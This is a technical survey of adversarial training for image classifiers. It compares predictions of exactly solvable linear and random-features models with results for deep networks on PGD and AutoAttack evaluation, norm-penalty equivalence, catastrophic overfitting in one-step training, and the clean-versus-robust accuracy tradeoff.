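# Which predictions of exactly solvable linear models hold for adversarially trained deep networks

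## The solvable models and the predictions they make

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models less vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to their inputs. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training perturbs every training input, within a set limit, to make the model's loss on it as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case loss. The resulting models resist such attacks much better, but they tend to do worse on unaltered inputs. The effects of adding data or parameters also vary from one setting to another.

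Theorists can calculate these side effects exactly in a few simple models, including linear regression, linear classification and two-layer networks with a frozen random first layer. Formulas for these models give test error as a function of perturbation strength, the amount of data and the number of parameters. Deep networks trained in the usual way have no comparable formulas. Theorists often offer the simple models as explanations of what experimenters see in deep networks, but only experiments on deep networks can show whether those explanations hold.

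### Budgets, attacks and robust error

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss, and $\delta$ a perturbation from an allowed set $S$. In practice, an average over the training set replaces the expectation. The set $S$ is usually a ball of radius ε, the perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each coordinate to ε, so every pixel of an image can change by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over all of them. In $d$ dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains perturbations of Euclidean length up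 to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so how large a perturbation a given ε allows depends on the norm.

Clean error is the error on unperturbed test inputs, and robust error is the error on test inputs under the worst perturbation within the budget. The regression papers call these standard risk and adversarial risk. The test budget can differ from the training budget.

Nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation of a network's input. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget if it has left. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took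 this as evidence that an attack relying only on gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated, higher-loss perturbations might exist.

A failed attack doesn't prove that no perturbation would have worked, so any measured robust error is a lower bound on the true one, and sometimes a loose one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. If a network's raw output scores are very large, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so PGD makes no progress and the network looks robust. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the same attack work.

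Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The others are FAB, a gradient attack of a different design, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it became a common way to evaluate them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that scores more than 120 defences with it, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it. When networks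 are compared with theory, a weak attack may fail more often on some models than on others, so a trend across widths or budgets can largely reflect the attack rather than the networks.

### Three models with exact answers

In the linear models this difficulty disappears, because the worst perturbation has a simple formula.

**Linear regression.** *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) uses $n$ inputs $x_i$, each with $p$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The labels are $y_i = \langle x_i, \theta_0\rangle + w_i$, where $\theta_0$ is an unknown true weight vector and $w_i$ is Gaussian noise. The learner fits $\langle x, \theta\rangle$ by adversarial training with squared loss and an ℓ2 perturbation budget. The task has two constants, the noise level $\sigma^2$ and the signal strength $V^2 = \|\theta_0\|_2^2/p$,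 both measured per coordinate.

**Linear classification.** *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) studies data with labels $y = \pm 1$ and Gaussian inputs centred at $y\mu$. The classifier predicts the sign of $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ and is trained with a decreasing convex loss such as the logistic loss. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) independently solves much the same problem, and adds ridge regularization and a model in which the label depends on a noisy linear score.

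**Random features.** In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) still generated the labels from a linear rule with noise, but fitted them with a two-layer network, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j, x\rangle)$. Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a shifted ReLU, which is flat below zero and rises linearly above it. The $N$ first-layer vectors $w_j$ are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights $\theta_j$. The number of parameters can change independently of the input dimension $d$.

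### What an exact asymptotic result is

All three analyses take the proportional limit, in which sample size, input dimension and (for random features) parameter count go to infinity together with their ratios held fixed. In linear regression the ratio is $n/p$, the number of training examples per parameter. At finite size the fitted weights depend on the random training set in a complicated way, but in the limit the few quantities that determine test error no longer depend on which training set was drawn.

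Regression shows how few there are. Write $R$ for clean error, which equals the noise level plus the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, all per coordinate. Write $b = \|\hat\theta\|_2/\sqrt{p}$ for the normalized length of the fitted weights. For a test budget ε, Javanmard and colleagues showed that

$$\text{robust error} = R + \varepsilon^2 b^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\, b\,\sqrt{R}.$$

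The estimation error and the weight norm therefore determine both the clean and the robust test error. At the same clean error, a model with a smaller weight norm has a lower robust error. For example, with clean error $R = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the robust error is about 3.06 when the weight norm $b$ is 0.8 and about 2.49 when it is 0.4.

Javanmard and colleagues proved that the two numbers for the adversarially trained model come from a min-max problem in five scalar variables. The problem contains the ratio $n/p$, the budget ε, the noise σ and the signal $V$, but no data. It has a unique solution, which a computer finds quickly by ordinary gradient steps. Here "exact" means that solving the problem with these four inputs gives both errors.

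Classification works in a similar way. When each class is Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give clean accuracy as $\Phi\big(\langle\mu,\hat\theta\rangle/\|\hat\theta\|_2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Robust accuracy has the same form, except that ε times a norm of the weights is subtracted from the numerator. That norm is the Euclidean norm for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget. For ℓ2, robust accuracy therefore simplifies to $\Phi\big(\langle\mu,\hat\theta\rangle/\|\hat\theta\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)$, so in this model any change to the weights that improves one accuracy also improves the other. For ℓ∞, a change to the weights can improve one accuracy while reducing the other.

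These results rely mainly on the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which sharpens an inequality Gordon published in 1988. Roughly, the theorem lets a theorist replace an optimization problem that contains the full random data matrix with one that contains only two random vectors and has the same limiting answer. The random features result also needs a proof that the features behave like Gaussian ones.

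The formulas assume infinite size, but they closely match simulations at $p = 1000$ in regression, at dimensions of 400 and 200 in the two classification papers, and at $d = 100$ with 300 samples for random features. If the predictions fail for deep networks, the data and the models are therefore more likely causes than the infinite-size limit.

### The predictions

Six predictions follow from these models and their close relatives.

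- Adversarial training acts like a penalty on the norm of the weights.
- When $n/p$ is large, clean error barely changes at very small training budgets and then rises at an accelerating rate as the budget grows.
- Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowers clean error when $n/p$ is small and raises it when $n/p$ is large.
- Under a strong enough attack, more training data can make the trained model worse.
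- Test error can show double descent (a fall, a rise to a peak and a second fall as model size grows), and the peak moves to larger $p/n$ as ε grows.
- In a random features model, a large number of features per training example raises robust error.

These predictions differ in how general they are. The norm penalty follows algebraically from the training loss, so it holds at any size in the linear models. The claims about clean error and the moving peak come from regression with squared loss and an ℓ2 budget. Even there, the accelerating rise in clean error must eventually stop, because a large enough budget drives the weights to zero, where clean error is $\sigma^2 + V^2$. The claim that more data can hurt comes from Min, Chen and Karbasi, who used a linear loss that gives the trained classifier in closed form. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out that this analysis does not focus on the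 regime where data and parameters grow together.

The solvable models also make conflicting predictions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found no double descent in classification, and neither did Taheri and colleagues with the hinge loss, for any budget they tried. For ℓ2 budgets, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that adversarial training either left clean accuracy unchanged or improved it at every sample ratio they plotted. For ℓ∞ budgets, Taheri and colleagues found a pattern closer to the one in regression, where adversarial training had no effect on clean accuracy at very small sample ratios, improved it at moderate ones and reduced it at very large ones.

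The predictions also depend on tuning. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) solves a classification model that keeps sample size, feature count and the dimension of the underlying signal separate. With the regularization and the training budget both set to their best values, more data lowers every error the paper computes. Extra features raise some measures of robust error and lower another, and some of those trends reverse at extreme feature counts. A network whose results contradict the regression formulas may still agree with the classification formulas, which describe a setting closer to image classification.

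### What would count as a test on a network

The main risk of misreading the linear models comes from $p$, which is both the number of parameters and the dimension of the input. Raising $p$ with $n$ fixed adds input coordinates, and because $V^2$ is a per-coordinate quantity, each new coordinate carries as much signal as the old ones, so the learning task grows. Widening a network makes the model bigger but leaves the images the same. Hassani and Javanmard give this difference as one of their reasons for leaving linear models for random features.

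An experiment that varies width can't test a prediction about $n/p$, but it can be compared with the random features prediction. Varying the number of training images with the architecture fixed is a fairer test of $n/p$, since in the linear model too one can change $n$ without changing the task. The double-descent peak can be tested the same way. The formula depends only on the ratio, so a peak that moves to larger $p/n$ should appear at smaller training sets when $p$ is fixed.

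| In the formulas | On a network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | Training budget or test budget | The formulas tie ε to the input dimension; the norm may differ |
| Sample ratio $n/p$ | Training-set size, same architecture | $p$ is also the input dimension |
| Overparameterization ratio $N/n$ | Width, same training set | $N$ counts hidden units and trained weights at once; in a deep network the weights grow roughly as the square of the width |
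| Exact minimizer of the robust training loss | Network after a chosen number of epochs | The formulas for the minimizer contain no training time |
| Noise σ and signal $V$ | No counterpart | Photographs come with no true linear rule |

Robustness curves also depend on whether the training and test budgets vary together. Javanmard and colleagues vary the training budget and hold the test budget fixed, which shows how training affects the model. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set the two budgets equal, so robust accuracy falls as ε grows partly because the test gets harder. Network experiments use both designs, and their curves aren't interchangeable. The numerical value of a budget also can't be carried directly from one setting to another, because its size relative to the input depends on the dimension. In the regression model, a typical input has length about $\sqrt{p}$, so an ℓ2 perturbation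 of fixed size ε is about a fraction $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$ of that length. Taheri and colleagues divide their ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the dimension for a similar reason, since the attack would otherwise overwhelm the signal as the dimension grows.

A network can also agree with a prediction to different degrees. It agrees in sign if its error moves in the predicted direction, and in shape if its error curve bends or peaks as the formula requires and the peak shifts the right way when ε changes. It agrees in numbers if the formula gives its actual error, but this is mostly unachievable for photographs because there is no σ or $V$ to plug in. Agreement in sign is weak evidence for the linear theory, because many ways of restraining a model help when data are scarce. A network that gains clean accuracy from adversarial training on a small dataset is therefore consistent with many other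 explanations too. Agreement in shape is better evidence because fewer rival explanations imply the same curve.

All of the solvable models keep their features fixed. The linear ones use the raw coordinates, and the random features model uses features drawn before any data arrive. An ordinary network changes its hidden layers in response to the data during training, which is called feature learning. Some very wide networks hardly do this, because their weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. The formulas are most likely to hold in this regime, known as lazy training. Vilucchio and colleagues state that their model leaves out feature learning, but they saw the same qualitative trends when they replaced their linear classifier with a trained two-layer ReLU network and kept the same artificial data. That experiment changed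 only the model, whereas comparing Gaussian regression with a deep image classifier also changes the data, the loss, the norm and the stopping time, any of which could cause a mismatch.

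## How the attack changes the training loss

The first of the six predictions is that adversarial training acts like a penalty on the norm of the weights. It comes from solving for the attacker's best perturbation, which takes a few lines of algebra for a linear model and gives an exact answer. For a deep network, the same algebra gives only an approximation, which can be accurate for one network and fail completely for another with the same architecture.

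### The worst perturbation in a linear model

Take one training example with input $x$ and label $y$, and let $r = y - \langle x,\theta\rangle$ be the residual, the amount by which the prediction falls short of the label. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$ to the prediction, so the squared loss becomes $(r - \langle\delta,\theta\rangle)^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle|$ is at most $\|\delta\|_2\|\theta\|_2$, which under an ℓ2 budget is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. To reach that limit, a perturbation must have length ε and point either along θ or directly against it. The attacker picks whichever sign pushes the prediction further from the label:

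$$\delta^\star = -\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(r-\langle\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

For example, let $\theta = (3,4)$, which has length 5, and suppose the prediction is 2 too low, so the ordinary loss is 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the worst perturbation is $(-0.3,-0.4)$. It lowers the prediction by another $0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5$, and the loss rises to $(2+2.5)^2 = 20.25$.

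Budgets measured in other norms need a different norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the general result as $(|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest value $|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle|$ can take when δ has size one in the attacker's norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute weights. In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows the perturbation $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which lowers the prediction by $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$ and raises the loss to 30.25.

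The robust-accuracy formulas for classification use this same dual norm of the weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) also concludes that adversarial training of a linear classifier penalizes the dual norm of its weights.

Since θ is the same for every example, so is the worst perturbation, up to sign. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the input is $-2r\theta$, so a single gradient step of length ε lands exactly on the worst perturbation, and the repeated steps of PGD don't improve it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) also finds the worst perturbation exactly in one step, by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

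The norm penalty appears when one multiplies out the square and averages over the training set:

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

With an ℓ2 budget, the last term is the penalty of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the loss. The middle term, which ridge regression lacks, grows with the average size of the residuals, so it penalizes large weights more when the model fits the data badly. In practice the difference can be small. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted ten variables to a measure of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. As they varied the ℓ∞ budget, the coefficients followed almost the same paths as those of the Lasso, which penalizes the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 version resembled ridge regression, except at budgets large enough to drive the weights to zero.

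The same expansion explains the robust-error formula of Javanmard and colleagues. The formula contains the constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ because the residual on a fresh Gaussian test point is Gaussian, and its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation.

### The same calculation for a network

Write $\ell(x)$ for a network's loss at input $x$, with the label and weights held fixed. For a small perturbation,

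$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the input and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. If the curvature term is negligible, the attacker faces a linear problem again, and the worst loss is $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*$. The dual norm of the input gradient has taken the place of the dual norm of the weights.

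The expansion is exact for linear regression. The gradient has length $2|r|\|\theta\|_2$ and the curvature matrix is $2\theta\theta^\top$, so the three terms in the numerical example are 4, 10 and 6.25, which add up to 20.25. The first-order expansion leaves out the third term and gives 14. A linear model's squared loss is curved only along $\theta$, so the gradient changes length as the input moves but stays on the same line. This is why the attack needs only one step.

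A deep network differs from a linear model in two ways. Its input gradient varies from image to image, so in general no single attack direction works for every example. The size of its weights is also a poor guide to its robustness. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the weight norm a great deal but leaves the function, and therefore its robustness, the same. A penalty that imitates adversarial training therefore has to act on how strongly the outputs respond to the input.

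*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that PGD training is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of the network's Jacobian at the training inputs, provided the attack maximizes the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input, and its operator norm is the largest output change that a perturbation of size one can cause in the linearized network. For a linear model with one output, the Jacobian is the weight vector and its operator norm is $\|\theta\|_*$, so the linear result is a special case. In the paper's experiments, attacks lined up with the input directions that the Jacobian amplifies most, and adversarial training reduced that amplification. The proof relies on linearizing the network and doesn't directly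 cover the usual cross-entropy attack.

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off. This condition is hard to meet under a standard image attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have Euclidean length $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of that length.

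How well the approximation holds at this scale depends heavily on training. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares one-step and 20-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On the normally trained network, one FGSM step left 38.0% accuracy and 20 steps of PGD left 0.2%. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one gradient step was then nearly as effective as 20.

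They also measured how closely the input gradient lines up with the direction of greatest curvature, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and two random directions score about 0.02. Adversarial training raised the average from 0.43 to 0.90. In linear regression it is exactly 1, so by this measure too, training made the network behave more like the solvable model, at least near the data.

### Penalties in place of attacks

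If adversarial training works through the gradient and curvature terms, penalizing those terms directly should make a network robust without any attack during training. Researchers first tried penalizing the gradient alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged that these attempts either gave little robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested thoroughly. Even when the gradient is small at an image, the loss can climb steeply a short distance away.

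Their analysis shows how much curvature can matter. Suppose the loss is quadratic near an image, the gradient has length $g$ and points in the direction of greatest curvature $\nu$, and the loss must rise by $c$ before the network misclassifies. The shortest perturbation that fools the network then has length

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $g = c = 1$, an attacker must move the image a distance close to 1 when the curvature is near zero, and 0.5 when the curvature is 4. This distance can therefore differ by a factor of two between networks with the same loss and gradient at an image.

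To test this, they penalized $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$, the change in the gradient over a short step $h$ along its own sign direction $z$, and fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 epochs. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went further. They defined a local-linearity measure

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\big|,$$

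the largest error the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget. A perturbation can then change the loss by at most the first-order amount plus γ. Their training loss penalizes both.

| Penalty and network | Budget and attack | Robust accuracy with the penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, PGD | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Curvature, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, PGD | 41.4% | 45.8% |
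| Linearity, WideResNet-28-8, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, multi-targeted | 51.1% | 48.8% |
| Linearity, ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4/255, untargeted | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Linearity, ResNet-152, ImageNet | 16/255, untargeted | 6.1% | 6.3% |

The curvature penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to within four to eight points of adversarial training. A gradient-free attack on the wider network found no more errors than PGD, so the gain wasn't an artefact of misleading gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that higher-order effects or imperfect tuning might explain the remaining gap.

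The linearity penalty did better than adversarial training at moderate budgets, and training on ImageNet took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 it gave no gain in robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. This is strong evidence that local linearity can produce robustness at moderate budgets, but not that a network can do without an attack, because finding the point of greatest nonlinearity is itself an inner maximization, though two steps were enough on ImageNet at 4/255.

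Newer work keeps the form of the linear result and relies less on the approximation. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's raw output scores. If a perturbation changes those scores by $\Delta$, the perturbed loss is at most

$$\ell(x) + \langle\Delta,\nabla_f\ell\rangle + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2,$$

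where $\nabla_f\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the scores. The terms correspond to those of the linear formula: the clean loss, a first-order change and a squared change in the output. Unlike the expansion in the input, this bound holds for a perturbation of any size. Training on it in place of the usual adversarial loss made several existing one-step methods more robust. An attack still has to supply the perturbation, however, so the bound offers no protection if the attack is bad.

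*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) comes closer to the linear model's single attack direction. Its method penalizes the network's response along a small set of sensitive input directions, without computing gradients with respect to the input. In one test, these directions spanned 7 of 784 input dimensions. Removing the part of adversarial perturbations that lay along them eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing a random seven-dimensional component had almost no effect. Most of the vulnerability therefore lay in a few directions, but about a third did not. Multi-step adversarial training still performed substantially better than this method at large budgets.

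### When one gradient step stops working

Adversarial training with FGSM would require little compute if one gradient step worked as well for networks as it does for linear models. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM training can work for networks and described how it fails. In catastrophic overfitting, a network that is becoming robust suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks, often within one epoch, but still resists the one-step attack used in training. This differs from robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the step's starting point and size.

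| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

"Fast is better than free" concludes that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, although seven-step PGD training had more than four points higher robust accuracy in the paper's own comparison. It attributes the benefit of the random start to training on more varied perturbations.

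Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, disputed that explanation. A random start followed by clipping shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. They removed the random start, reduced the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start (both with early stopping). The random start also failed once they raised the perturbation budget to 10/255.

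They then tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 when the loss is linear throughout the budget. In one run the network collapsed around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The linear approximation had been good for most of training and then became poor within an epoch.

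Comparison with the linear model suggests why. One-step training minimizes the loss at a single point near each image. A linear model can lower this loss only by reducing its residual or its weight norm, and a smaller norm helps against every perturbation. A network can also bend the loss surface so that the loss is low at that point and high around it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also proved that a very wide network of this kind has an alignment of at least 0.5 at random initialization. The nonlinearity in the small network therefore came from a filter that training had changed. The solvable models have no trained filters, so they can't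 fail this way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, which penalizes misaligned gradients, prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Using more attack steps also helps but doesn't always prevent the collapse. Qin and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy from adversarial training with one or two PGD steps and about 46% with four or more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained successfully with two steps at the same budget, but their two-step training collapsed at larger ones.

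Two papers from 2026 follow the collapse batch by batch. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapsed network trained at 8/255 can resist an FGSM step of 6/255 but fail under one of 2/255. This is impossible in linear regression, because the worst-case loss can only rise with ε. The paper also measured the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step. It showed that, for small steps, only the part of the curvature that changes the gradient's direction lowers this cosine, and linear regression has no such part. In the paper's FGSM run, the cosine began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

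Their training method shortens the step when it detects curvature in the loss. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the longest step allowed, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step length. It reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, while two other one-step methods scored below 2% with settings carried over from earlier work. The data, as well as the training method, affects how close to linear the loss stays, so success on CIFAR-10 is limited evidence that the linear approximation holds on other datasets.

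Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between one checkpoint and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then evaluated the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Once the one-step attack misses the worst perturbation, the training loss no longer measures worst-case loss and does little to move the weights back toward robust values.

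Other recent accounts describe what the network has learned by the time it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. Both accounts are compatible with a loss surface that is no longer linear, but neither explains why the change is so abrupt.

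Pan's comparison of about twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10, scored with AutoAttack at 8/255, suggests that enforcing linearity is not the best way to make one-step training work. GradAlign reached 48.0% robust accuracy. ELLE, a newer local-linearity penalty, averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. Pan's own method reached 50.5%, about the same as multi-step training with weight averaging. It penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. None of its four runs collapsed, though Pan notes that so few runs can't rule out a high failure rate. In a linear model, the largest difference between clean and perturbed outputs is exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, so Pan's penalty is a closer counterpart of the linear model's norm penalty than any limit on the size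 of a network's weights.

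## The cost in clean accuracy as the perturbation budget grows

The norm penalty pulls the weights toward zero, away from the weights that best predict unattacked data. Once there is enough data to estimate those best weights well, adversarial training therefore reduces clean accuracy. For linear regression, one can calculate the increase in clean error exactly. This calculation gives the second of the six predictions, that clean error barely changes at small budgets and then rises faster and faster.

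### The best weights under attack

With unlimited data, the learner minimizes robust error over the whole population. In the error formulas of Javanmard and colleagues, the weight vector θ matters only through its length and its distance from the true weights $\theta_0$. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along $\theta_0$ is closest to it, so it has the lowest clean error and therefore the lowest robust error. A vector longer than $\theta_0$ has higher clean and robust error than $\theta_0$ itself. The best weights are therefore $c\,\theta_0$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1.

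Substituting $c\,\theta_0$ into the formulas for clean error $R$ and robust error $A$ leaves a problem in one variable:

$$R(c) = \sigma^2 + (1-c)^2V^2, \qquad A(c) = R(c) + \varepsilon^2c^2V^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,c\,V\sqrt{R(c)}.$$

With unit signal and unit noise ($V = \sigma = 1$), minimizing $A(c)$ numerically gives these values.

| Budget ε | Best $c$ | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error of the true weights |
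|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 2.76 |
| 0.886 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.20 |

Between successive rows, clean error rises at average rates of 0.19, 0.74, 1.66 and 2.59 per unit of ε. It stops rising at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\pi}/2 \approx 0.886$. From there on, the best model is the zero vector, which predicts zero for every input. For other noise levels, the rise stops at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;V/\sqrt{V^2+\sigma^2}$, so it stops at a smaller ε when the task is noisier.

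These budgets are small compared with the input. At $p = 1000$, a perturbation of length 0.5 is less than 2% of a typical input's length. But the perturbation points along the weights, so it shifts the true model's prediction by half the prediction's typical size. Smaller weights reduce this shift proportionally.

Clean error rises slowly at first because it is at its minimum at $c = 1$. A slight shrinkage raises it only in proportion to the square of the shrinkage, while the attack's extra damage falls in direct proportion to the shrinkage. For small ε the best choice is roughly $1-c \approx \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\sigma/V$, which makes the clean error about $\sigma^2(1 + 2\varepsilon^2/\pi)$. Doubling a small budget therefore roughly quadruples the increase in clean error.

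### The tradeoff at a fixed test budget

The table changes the training and test budgets together. Fixing the test budget at 0.5 and varying the model shows the trade-offs available to a defender. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model lowers one of its two errors, $R$ and $A$, without raising the other. Javanmard and colleagues find these models by minimizing $\lambda R + A$ for different weights $\lambda \ge 0$, and every solution is again a shrunken copy of $\theta_0$.

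With unit signal and noise, the Pareto curve starts at the true weights, where clean error is 1 and robust error is 2.05, and ends at $c = 0.52$, where clean error is 1.23 and robust error is 1.76. Shrinking the weights further increases both errors. Giving the two errors equal weight ($\lambda = 1$) gives $c \approx 0.74$, with clean error 1.07 and robust error 1.81. That model achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction in robust error with less than a third of the increase in clean error seen at the end of the curve.

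More data does not remove this tradeoff. Javanmard and colleagues proved that as $n/p$ grows, adversarial training with a suitable training budget reaches any chosen point on the Pareto curve. With less data, the trained models have higher errors than those on the curve. But the curve itself assumes that $\theta_0$ is known exactly. Even then, an attacker can move every prediction by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$, and a linear model can reduce this shift only by making $\|\theta\|_2$ smaller.

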